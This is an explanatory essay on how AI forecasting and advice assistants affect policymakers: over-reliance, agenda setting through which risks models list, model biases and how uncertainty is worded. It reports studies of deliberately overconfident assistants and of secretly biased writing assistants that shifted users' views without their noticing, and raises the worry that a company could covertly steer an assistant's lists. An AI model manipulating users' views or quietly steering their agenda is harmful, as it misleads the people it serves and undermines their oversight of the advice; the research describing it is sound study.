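A high weight on an AI forecast can be justified. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as relying on a model beyond what its capabilities justify, either by accepting wrong output or by delegating decisions inappropriately. The paper distinguishes this behaviour from trust, since a hurried official may use a forecast without trusting it. The opposite error is under-reliance, or giving good advice too little weight.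 If a person and an AI forecaster are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the AI forecast is 0.5, so 0.4 would be slightly too low.

### Advising someone who may also ask a chatbot

Suppose an analyst knows that a popular chatbot overstates the risk of coups, but does not know whether the minister will consult it. Liu and Sinchaisri derive the best advice for this situation. Say the true risk is 30%, the chatbot's forecast is 50%, and a minister with no prior view averages whatever numbers they see. If the minister is certain to ask the chatbot, the analyst should say 10%, because the average of 10% and 50% is 30%. If the minister is certain not to, the analyst should say 30%. If the minister is equally likely to ask or not, the best compromise is 26%. The minister's estimate is then too low without the chatbot, at 26%, and too high with it, at 38%.

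The city manager game tested a simpler version. In some rounds, the city's AI advice was off by the same amount as the personal assistant's but in the opposite direction, so the average of the two was exactly right. Players' final forecasts were still off by 25 units on average, compared with 30 when the city's advice was not adjusted, and that difference could be due to chance. Players who gave some weight to their own estimates, or weighted the two sources unequally, did not get the full correction.

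A real analyst would not know the right answer, and would have to give the minister a number the analyst did not believe. Showing the minister the chatbot's record of forecasting coups would be more honest.

### A careful assistant and a flawed one

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot improves people's forecasts. The researchers preregistered the experiment by publishing their planned analysis before collecting data. In November 2023, paid online participants forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead. The final sample of 991 excluded people who failed an attention check or did not use their chatbot.

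Each participant got one of three chatbots at random. Two used GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, without internet access. One, the careful assistant, had instructions to act as a superforecaster, start from base rates, weigh the evidence on both sides and give ranges. The other, the flawed assistant, had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group got an older, weaker model with instructions not to make forecasts. Everyone had to send at least one message and could use the chatbot as much as they liked beyond that.

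The table shows how far each assistant's own forecast was from the truth, followed by the average error of the people in each group. The groups' errors are in standard deviations of the control group's errors on that question.

| Question | Careful assistant alone | Flawed assistant alone | Control group | Group with careful assistant | Group with flawed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
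| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in a month | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per US dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The careful assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the flawed one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). This is puzzling because the flawed assistant's own forecasts were worse on every question and always too high.

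The bitcoin question partly explains this result. Many people in the other two groups gave answers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused the network's computing rate with the price of a bitcoin. The flawed assistant's group gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the flawed one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data.

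A reduction of 29% is still surprising for an assistant designed to mislead. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. Another explanation is that the assistant prevented wild guesses. Few people know how many commercial flights operate worldwide, and a forecast 46% too high is far better than a guess wrong by a factor of ten. The researchers had planned to trim extreme answers only in the control group, but these were common enough that they trimmed them in all three groups.

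The medians support this explanation, because a few wild guesses barely affect a median. When the researchers used each group's median result on each question and left out bitcoin, the average error was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the careful assistant and 0.28 with the flawed one. So the flawed assistant improved the average forecast but made the typical one worse. An official who already knows the rough size of a number would gain little from protection against wild guesses, but could still adopt the assistant's bias.

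The experiment also had no group working without a chatbot, so the gains are relative to people with a weak one, which might itself have helped or harmed them. The study reports no estimates from participants before they used the chatbot, so how much weight they gave its advice is unknown. It also did not test whether people with an assistant forecast better than the assistant alone. Its models are three years old. Current systems can search for news and forecast much better, so their advice may help more, but their remaining errors may be harder to notice.

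### Confident wording

Readers may respond to the tone of a forecast's written reasons as well as to the number. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people in the US relied heavily on language models' answers whether the models expressed confidence or simply stated the answer. It traced the models' overconfident wording to post-training, in which the people who rated answers were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Bridgewater's researchers, however, suspected that raters reward caution in probabilities. Both could be right if a model gives a cautious probability but explains it in confident language.

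Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how the effect of wording varies between languages. For each of French, German and Japanese, they gave 45 bilingual people hard geography questions in that language and in English. Participants saw only the start of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

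The researchers separately measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it expressed strong certainty on a multiple-choice test. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of the chance that a reader would rely on a confident wrong answer.

| Language | Relied on confident wording | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
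| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o used weaker expressions of certainty more often in Japanese than in English, but participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. When a ministry translates a forecast, the translation may therefore convey less doubt than the original.

Rathi and colleagues call the product "overreliance risk", but it does not show that people relied too much. GPT-4o's confident English answers were right 89% of the time, and people relied on confident wording only 66% of the time. The case for over-reliance is stronger for the smallest model studied, Llama 3.1 8B, whose confident answers were wrong 38% of the time in English and 70% in Japanese. The participants also had only the wording to judge by, whereas an official reading a forecast can consider the reasons but cannot look up the answer.

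### Judging startups under time pressure

A model can also influence a decision without making a forecast. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people with experience of business strategy decisions watched pitch videos for two startups and predicted which would be more successful. The startup selling a portable water filter bottle did well, and the one selling a charging and storage device for power sockets failed. Some participants had a chatbot based on GPT-4o that listed each startup's pros and cons from the video transcripts. Some also had only three minutes to evaluate each startup.

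| | Correct without the chatbot | Correct with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Time limit | 54% | 65% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the study does not rule out a useful gain. Combining the two rows gives 58% correct without the chatbot and 65% with it. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 3 points worse to 18 points better.

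Without a time limit, people who used the chatbot considered about nine kinds of strategic factor across the two startups, compared with four for those who did not. Chatbot users also reported more information overload, felt more pressed for time and remembered fewer of their own points. Listing more considerations did not clearly lead to better predictions.

There was only one pair of startups, so anything that made people favour the water bottle would have looked like foresight. A test with many pairs could separate better judgment from a preference for one kind of product.

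### When a person and a model do better together

Combining two forecasts helps most when their errors differ. If neither forecaster is biased, a weighted average can beat the better one only if

correlation between their errors < smaller typical error / larger typical error

Suppose an AI forecaster is typically off by 20 points and an analyst by 30. Combining their forecasts can help only if the correlation between their errors is below 20/30, or 0.67.

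| Correlation between errors | AI alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.6 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 21.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.9 | 20.0 | 24.4 | 20.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the analyst's forecast should get a weight of only 0.14. Averaging the two forecasts equally would give a worse forecast than the AI system's own.

People rarely know the best weights. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone who is unsure how good an AI system is can still be certain of gaining from it. Comparing cases where the truth is the same, they find that a gain is guaranteed if the AI's errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's, provided that the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat informative. If the errors do tend to go the same way, a gain is guaranteed only when

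γ < δ × n

where γ is the highest plausible covariance between the two errors, δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the person's own estimates that is noise. A very good forecaster has a small n, so even a slight overlap in errors can remove the guarantee. Such a forecaster may still gain in practice, but cannot be sure of it.

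Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5 with expert human forecasters on 181 ForecastBench questions. GPT-5's errors had a correlation of 0.96 with the humans' errors, and after statistical correction, combining the two sets of forecasts did not improve on the human forecasts alone. They conclude that the errors overlap too much for people to gain reliably from the model's forecasts.

The ForecastBench result is weak evidence for that conclusion. As in Spiro's study, subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts inflates the correlation. The scores also look wrong, possibly because some forecasts or outcomes were coded the wrong way round. The experts' mean squared error was 0.514, more than twice what always answering 50% would have given. Prompting GPT-5 to give an unreasonable forecast, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, improved its score from 0.451 to 0.216.

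The same researchers' second test, on the results of 43 social science experiments, did not produce such implausible scores. Human and GPT-5-mini errors had a correlation of 0.22, and combining the two sets of forecasts cut the squared error by about 3% compared with the corrected human forecasts. Prompting the model to disagree with typical forecasters made the correlation negative and increased the reduction to about 6%. None of the other 11 combinations of prompt and dataset produced a negative correlation.

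### From online participants to officials

None of these experiments set out to test serving officials, intelligence analysts or elected politicians. The participants most like them were the people with strategy experience who judged the startups. Evidence from real forecasting communities is also thin, because Spiro's study of Metaculus crowds covered a period too soon after ChatGPT's launch to show much about ChatGPT's influence.

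Officials probably also follow advice only partly, but they may not give it the same weight of about 0.4. An experienced analyst has more reason to keep a first estimate than a student forecasting grant applications does, and a minister asking about an unfamiliar country may not have a first estimate.

Government advice also passes through several people, which none of the experiments tested. Suppose an analyst starts at 20%, reads an AI forecast of 60% and moves to 36%, giving the forecast a weight of 0.4. The minister reads the analyst's figure, checks the same AI system and moves 0.4 of the remaining distance, to about 46%. The AI forecast now has a total weight of 0.64, although neither person gave it more than 0.4. The minister may also take the analyst's figure as independent support for the AI forecast, even though the analyst had already used that forecast.

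A ministry could measure how much its analysts rely on AI forecasts by having them record an estimate before they see the AI forecast and another afterwards. Comparing both estimates with the forecast would immediately show how much weight the analysts gave it. Once enough of the events had resolved, the ministry could calculate which weight would have produced the most accurate forecasts, and whether its analysts had given the AI too much or too little.

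## How an assistant can steer what policymakers attend to

An assistant can steer a policymaker's agenda by influencing which problems and options they consider, as distinct from what they conclude about them. For example, if a minister asks a chatbot which risks to prepare for and it lists five, a sixth may never be discussed at the meeting. A ministry can measure how far an AI forecast shifts its analysts' views, but only on questions someone has thought to ask, so this measurement can miss the effect of leaving a risk off the list.

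### Agenda setting before chatbots

The classic study of this kind of influence is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, which looked at news coverage of the 1968 US presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They then compared the answers with about three and a half weeks of local and national coverage. The more coverage an issue got, the more often voters named it, with a correlation of 0.97. McCombs and Shaw took the idea from Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

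McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlation does not prove that coverage changed the voters' priorities. Editors may have covered what readers already cared about, and the Vietnam War would have caused both coverage and concern. The study also compared the priorities of voters as a group with the news as a whole, on only a handful of main issues, rather than comparing each voter's priorities with what that voter had read.

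*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) reports that researchers later extended the idea from issues to their attributes. For example, two newspapers could give immigration equal space while one writes about wages and the other about crime.

In the early 1960s, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made the related argument that people can use power to stop a matter from coming up for decision. They called this nondecision-making. Other researchers had been measuring power by looking at who got their way when a decision was made, which misses these cases. If a town council never discusses pollution from the local factory, there is no vote to study, but the factory's owner may have more power than anyone on the council. The encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making* describes how the practice limits debate to issues that seem safe and shuts out certain people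 and perspectives.

The owner of a polluting factory has a reason to keep pollution off the local council's agenda. An assistant may leave out a risk simply because few people wrote about it in the training text, or because the user asked for only five risks. The council would overlook the risk whether the owner or the assistant kept it off the agenda.

### Two accurate assistants, two budgets

Suppose a ministry can fund two emergency programmes and could ask either of two assistants for the three main risks over the next five years. Both assistants are well calibrated and, if asked, would give the same probability for any given risk in the table. They differ only in which three risks they list.

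| Risk | Probability | Damage a programme would prevent if it happened | Expected saving | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 20% | $1,000 million | $200 million | Both |
| Cyberattack on the power grid | 10% | $1,500 million | $150 million | Assistant A |
| Cut undersea cable | 15% | $600 million | $90 million | Assistant A |
| Livestock disease | 25% | $1,200 million | $300 million | Assistant B |
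| Severe heatwave | 40% | $600 million | $240 million | Assistant B |

A ministry that uses assistant A will choose flood defences and grid security, and expect to save $350 million. If it uses assistant B, it will choose the livestock and heatwave programmes, and expect to save $540 million.

Accuracy scores would not show this difference. If the ministry scored both assistants on all five risks, they would get the same Brier score. If it scored each assistant only on the risks it listed, assistant A would have the better expected score (0.126, compared with 0.196 for assistant B), even though it would lead the ministry to the worse programmes. Assistant A would score better because Brier scores tend to be better for unlikely events, even when the probabilities are correct.

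This example measures all harm in money. In reality, a heatwave mostly kills old people, while livestock disease ruins farmers, and how to weigh one harm against the other is a political choice. Neither list would then necessarily be wrong, but the ministry would have made part of that choice without noticing.

The order of a list can also steer attention if a busy official reads only the first two items. The wording of the question can do the same. "How do we protect the grid from attack?" leads to answers about guards and firewalls, while "How do we keep the power on?" also brings in storms and old transformers. An assistant may also leave out options or groups of people. When asked about heatwaves, it may suggest cooling centres but omit shorter working hours, or consider the risk to pensioners and overlook people in prison. It may also add an unrequested recommendation, which gives the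 official a starting point before they have compared the options.

### What models put on their lists

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) gave 11 models 100 prompts asking for their top five suggestions on what to study, which career to pursue, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. The prompts did not mention AI, but 75% of the lists included it, usually in first place (its average position in those lists was 1.2). AI appeared in nearly every list about studying and startups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments.

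The researchers call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear, and AI may well be a good thing to study. They also tested the models on salaries, which they could check against official US records. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% on average for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by 10.2%, but the AI jobs in those pairs actually paid 2.7% more.

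The salary results show that the models overrate AI in at least one respect, which makes it more likely that they also suggest it too often. But the questions were about personal and business choices, and the models had no search and little or no extended reasoning. We can still only guess whether a current assistant would also put AI at the top of a ministry's list of investments.

A model's preferences may affect its answer most when the question contains little information. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models asked to recommend a product almost always chose a favoured brand if the products were otherwise identical, but this dominance disappeared when the products differed in quality. If policy advice works the same way, a model's preferences will affect its answer to a vague question such as "What should we worry about?" more than its answer to a detailed one.

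Detail did not help much in a study of business advice, however. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) tested models including ChatGPT and Claude on seven common dilemmas in business strategy. For different kinds of company, the models mostly favoured standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, using AI to help workers over replacing them, and long-term plans over short-term ones. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers compared such a model to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant".

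Any one of these recommendations could be right. Thinking long term is good advice for many companies, but not for one that is about to run out of cash. But the advice changed very little from one company to another, which is evidence of a fault. A manager who asked a second model would probably get the same answer and might take the agreement as confirmation.

Models may also rank some risks lower than specialists would. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated cybersecurity risks lower than human professionals did, and the gap was widest with the most experienced professionals. A ministry that ranked its risks by the models' ratings might put cyberattacks lower on its list than specialists would. The study compared the two sets of ratings with each other, not with actual attacks, so the specialists could be the ones who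 are wrong.

### Foreign-policy advice and the choice of options

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI tested seven models from 2024 on foreign policy. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about matters such as border disputes and trade agreements, then inserted different countries to make 66,473 questions. The models had to choose between two or three responses to each question.

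The models differed by more than chance only in scenarios about escalating a conflict. Qwen2 72B and the small Llama 3.1 8B recommended force significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ministry's choice of model could therefore have affected how aggressive the advice it received was, at least with models of that generation.

The models' recommendations also depended on which options they were given. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was not using it. When the researchers added the option of threatening force, Gemini mostly chose that. In scenarios about intervening abroad, every model was less likely to recommend a major intervention when a smaller one was available. Some drop is expected with more options, since a model choosing at random would pick each one 50% of the time with two options and 33% with three. But Gemini's shift was large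 enough to suggest that it favors middle options. If an assistant drafts the options and then recommends one, the recommendation may look moderate only because it falls between two more extreme options.

A similar problem affects the results on alliances. The models usually recommended "balancing" (building up strength against a rising power), which was an option in every alliance question. Each of the three alternatives appeared in only some of the questions. If the alternatives were equally common, a model choosing at random would recommend balancing 50% of the time and each alternative about 17%.

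The advice also depended on the country. When there were two options, three of the models recommended force more than half the time for the United States and the United Kingdom, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The results were much the same when the researchers used only scenarios that applied to all five countries. They suspect that the training data caused the differences, but did not test this. The benchmark has no correct answers, and the researchers did not give the scenarios to human experts, so the results cannot show whether diplomats would have favoured force more or less than the models did.

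Preferences that all models share are harder to notice. Every model recommended cooperation to each of the five countries more than 75% of the time. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* warns that this may not suit a period of great-power competition, in which states often hedge or use coercion, though others would consider it good advice.

### Influence that people do not notice

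Experiments with writing assistants show that an assistant can affect what people think without their realising it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. These people expressed more support for that side than people without the assistant, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

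A larger study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, repeated this with 2,582 people and topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants' views moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a scale from 1 to 5. Views also shifted among people who had accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias did not prevent the effect, and that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did.

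These experiments used deliberately biased assistants and measured opinions on topics the researchers had chosen, so they are evidence about how assistants affect people's conclusions, not which issues they consider. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that even a neutral assistant has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to present. Officials could plausibly absorb an assistant's choice of risks just as unknowingly, but none of these studies tested that.

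A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give one group of policy teams assistant A's list, a second group assistant B's, and a third group no list, then ask every team to name its own priorities a week later. The third group would show what teams would have considered without a list.

### Whether AI-written scenarios are alike

Foresight teams want scenarios that differ from one another so that a ministry can prepare for more than one future. We have little direct evidence on how varied AI-written scenarios are. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) compared very short scenarios written by people and by three old models on subjects such as ecology in Europe in 2030. GPT-4's scenarios had the smallest range of vocabulary. Vocabulary range is a poor measure of variety in ideas, because ten scenarios can describe the same drought in different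 words.

The same study found that experts could not tell the human scenarios from the AI ones. A ministry is therefore unlikely to notice a lack of variety unless it compares whole sets of scenarios instead of judging them one at a time.

Research on fiction does compare whole sets. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) found that stories by ten models resembled one another more than stories by people did. The frontier models tended towards an average story, close to what one person might write, so their stories lacked the variety of stories by many people. Telling the models what to avoid or making their word choice more random did not help much. Asking several models may not help either, since earlier research summarised in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that answers to open-ended questions were even more alike between models than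 within one model.

A richer prompt can make a model's texts less alike. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that the average similarity between a model's texts fell from 0.68 to 0.58 when researchers gave it a biography for each imaginary author. The AI texts in that study also varied more within genres than the human ones did, the opposite of D K and Hatzel's result. So the sameness depends partly on how people use the models. A foresight team could try asking for one scenario from a port manager's point of view and another from a nurse's.

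Changing the point of view may help less with estimates of risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated ransomware experts gave estimates that were on average within 6% of the human experts' but varied less, as with the simulated economists described earlier. A ministry that used such a panel to look for unusual worries would probably find fewer than it would with human experts.

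### Whether a model can widen the list

Ministers have never had a neutral list of risks. Newspapers choose what to print, consultants recommend services they can sell, and officials raise the problems their own departments handle. A fair evaluation compares an assistant's list with the list a ministry would have had without it.

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, note that human scenario workshops usually produce only three to five scenarios. Participants often choose the two factors they consider most uncertain and combine them to get four futures, so other factors get little attention. Experts may also concentrate on familiar futures, or tie every scenario to the first assumption someone mentions. Evidence is mixed on whether scenario planning counters these habits, as it is meant to.

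Surveys of experts have similar problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The researchers warn that volunteers may be unusually worried about AI, and that grouping risks into 24 categories may have hidden important differences. They also think their framing led them to undercount risks to animals. Policymakers who read only the final ranking will miss these limits, just as they may miss what a chatbot leaves out.

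An Australian state government tried using language models to widen the range of scenarios it considered. The pilot produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four and cut staff hours by 60% to 70%, according to *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a Queensland University of Technology article promoting the research. The models processed thousands of pages of policy documents in weeks rather than months. The article argues that relying on in-house experts narrows a government's perspective. *Human–Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, the paper on the pilot by Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, concludes that human experts still need to check the results.

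Saving time is useful because a government can then redo its scenarios whenever conditions change. But producing twice as many scenarios doesn't necessarily cover twice as many possibilities. The article gives no measure of how much the eight scenarios differed, or of whether they included a risk that officials would have missed. Scenarios drawn from policy documents may also repeat concerns that governments already have. The pilot's software merged items with similar meanings, which removes repetition but could also remove a small difference that matters, such as which group a policy would harm.

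Abdelwahed and colleagues widen the range of scenarios without a language model. An analyst writes rules for which events can follow from others, and their program, Polyscene, finds every outcome that a limited number of events can lead to. It does not rank these outcomes by likelihood, so it does not favor familiar ones. In one test, it started with six countries as they were in January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Its scenarios included wars between five of the 15 possible pairs of countries. By January 2026, three wars had broken out among the six countries, and the scenarios had included all three.

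Five pairs chosen at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But the researchers published the test after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced which countries and rules they chose. The program's search is exhaustive only within the six countries they chose, so its output cannot include a war involving any other country.

Language models can also rank priorities much as people do. In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025), a ranking of local climate policies based on GPT-4's scores largely matched one based on human judgment. However, the researchers chose the policies themselves, so the study did not test which policies the model would have proposed.

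The best example of a useful push is an anecdote from George Shinkle, a business professor, in UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*. He says an AI-written worst-case scenario shook a manufacturer's executives so much that they invested in local suppliers and digital resilience. The scenario put a neglected risk on their agenda, but it also steered them, and nobody knows whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

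One safeguard is to let decision makers choose the questions. Good Judgment takes its topics from them, and warns that forecasting can otherwise become a parlour game. This keeps the forecasts relevant, but also limits them to what decision makers already have in mind. A ministry could instead write its own list of questions first, then ask an assistant what is missing, so that the assistant can add to the agenda without replacing it.

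### The value of taking part

Foresight is meant to get decision makers to think through possible events, as well as to produce a better list of them. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell wrote several scenarios, including one in which producing countries restricted supply. When an oil embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already thought through such a disruption. Even a report with good scenarios would have been less useful to them if nobody had discussed it.

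Harford likens skipping such discussion to having a chatbot write an essay, because the user misses the thinking involved in drafting. The startup experiment described earlier is consistent with this comparison, since people who used a chatbot remembered fewer of their own points. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind. This research supports taking part in forecasting, but not scenario workshops specifically.

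A ministry can use AI and still get these benefits. Officials may have more time to argue about the scenarios if an assistant does the reading and a first draft, but they lose the part that Harford values if they use it to skip the meeting. Neither the Australian pilot nor the survey of foresight experts shows which use is more common.

### Who controls the predictions

Carissa Véliz, who wrote *Prophecy*, worries about the power that comes with prediction. Harford quotes her remark that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. He adds that accurate forecasts are not wholly reassuring when they come from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies. A forecast can change what happens, so a company whose forecasts governments trust could gain some influence over events.

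Control over what an assistant lists might be easier to abuse than control over the probabilities it gives. If a company made its assistant understate the risk of a banking crisis, someone could eventually compare the forecasts with outcomes, but if it made the assistant mention banking less often, there would be no forecast to check. These studies contain no evidence that a company has done this. Trabelsi and colleagues found that all 11 models overestimated AI salaries more than other salaries, which suits AI companies, but the models could have learned this from enthusiastic articles about AI.

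*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes a politician's use of a language model as a principal–agent problem, like hiring a lawyer whose work the client cannot fully judge. The politician cannot see the biases that training left in a model, either when delegating analysis to it or when choosing between competing models.

Human advisers omit risks too, but an assistant could repeat the same omission in every department that uses it. Few people outside a ministry will see the list its assistant produced, whereas newspapers can point out what a rival left off its front page. A ministry that keeps these lists could at least check after a crisis whether the assistant had mentioned the risk, and whether anyone in the ministry had thought of it first.

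## Presenting uncertainty and leaving the choice to the decision maker

Suppose a minister asks an assistant about tension with a neighbouring country and gets a one-line answer: "Conflict is likely. Prioritise border security." The answer does not define conflict or give a date, and "likely" could mean 55% or 90%. The minister can't tell whether the judgment rests on good evidence, what else the assistant considered, or why border security should come before other priorities, such as shelter for refugees. A developer can address each of these faults, but every fix takes some of the reader's time, and researchers have tested only some of the fixes.

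### Numbers or words

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate said that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was on the board that approved it, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official later asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

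Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied phrases to odds. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision, and he stopped trying to get the agencies to adopt it. Many organisations now use similar scales, but they differ from one another.

| Scale | Meaning of "likely" |
|---|---|
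| UK intelligence | 55–75% |
| US intelligence | 55–80% |
| NATO | 60–90% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 66–100% |

The UK figures come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The US figures come from *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for analysts. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the other three scales. An 85% chance is "likely" on those three scales, but "highly likely" on the UK scale and "very likely" on the US one. A language model trained on documents from all five organisations therefore has no single official definition of "likely" to learn.

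Readers also interpret probability words in their own ways. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 members of the public what range of probabilities analysts meant in sentences from US intelligence reports. Agreement with the official ranges averaged 32% when people saw only the words, and 66% when the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up note helped much less.

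The 32% figure overstates the misunderstanding. The study's main measure divides the overlap between two ranges by their total span, so someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–70%, well inside the US range, scores only 10/25, or 40%. The finding that brackets help is more reliable. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a later experiment with 1,202 people and NATO's scale, which also found that numerical ranges worked better than words alone, with or without the words beside them.

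British analysts use words because most of their judgments don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could seem too precise. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief argues that neither a person nor a language model can forecast human behaviour that finely. This objection is weaker for an AI forecaster with a long record, which can show whether events given 60% happen more often than those given 55%. But if two runs of a system typically differ by 6 percentage points, a forecast of 63.4% is falsely precise, and the developer should round it.

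Rounding can do harm when probabilities are close to zero. "Remote chance" on the UK scale covers probabilities up to about 5%, so it would describe both a dam with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and one with a 1 in 20 chance. If the evidence can support the distinction, the briefing should give the odds.

### How models use the same words

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what percentage each of 11 expressions of probability stood for. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but gave most of them higher numbers. Averaged across "likely" and "unlikely", the models' figures were about 5 points higher. The biggest gap was for "possible", which the models put at 51% and people at 37%.

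A reader may therefore infer a lower probability than the model assigned, which would be falsely reassuring if the event is a war. But the average gap is small compared with the differences between readers, and the figures for humans are decades old.

The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were 4.5 points from the original number on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's were 15 points away. Four of the smaller models were off by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than always answering 50. A forecast could therefore change if one model writes it in words and another summarises it.

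A model's hedges may also be a poor guide to whether it is right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's interpretations of 115 phrases and used them to convert two older models' hedges into numbers. In seven of eight tests, the numbers helped predict which answers were correct. In the eighth, on school maths problems, GPT-4o's hedges did worse than chance. The researchers propose estimating what each phrase means for a particular model from how often the model is right when it uses that phrase. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead trains the model to use phrases as people usually understand them.

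For forecasts, a developer can have the model give a number and let ordinary software add the official word for that probability, so that the two always agree. But the software does not control the rest of the text, and a model that gives war a 20% chance might still write that war "looms".

### Probability and confidence

A forecast of 50% can come from plenty of evidence or from none. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether the government will win the next by-election and whether it will win a new kind of vote that has never taken place. The government won 50 of the last 100 by-elections, and the forecaster gives 50% for both. If the government then wins one of each, the rule given earlier for coin flips raises the by-election forecast to (1 + 51) / (2 + 101), or 50.5%, and the other to (1 + 1) / (2 + 1), or 67%.

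Intelligence agencies try to convey this difference with a separate confidence rating. In Britain, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. US rules forbid analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a phrase such as "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread.

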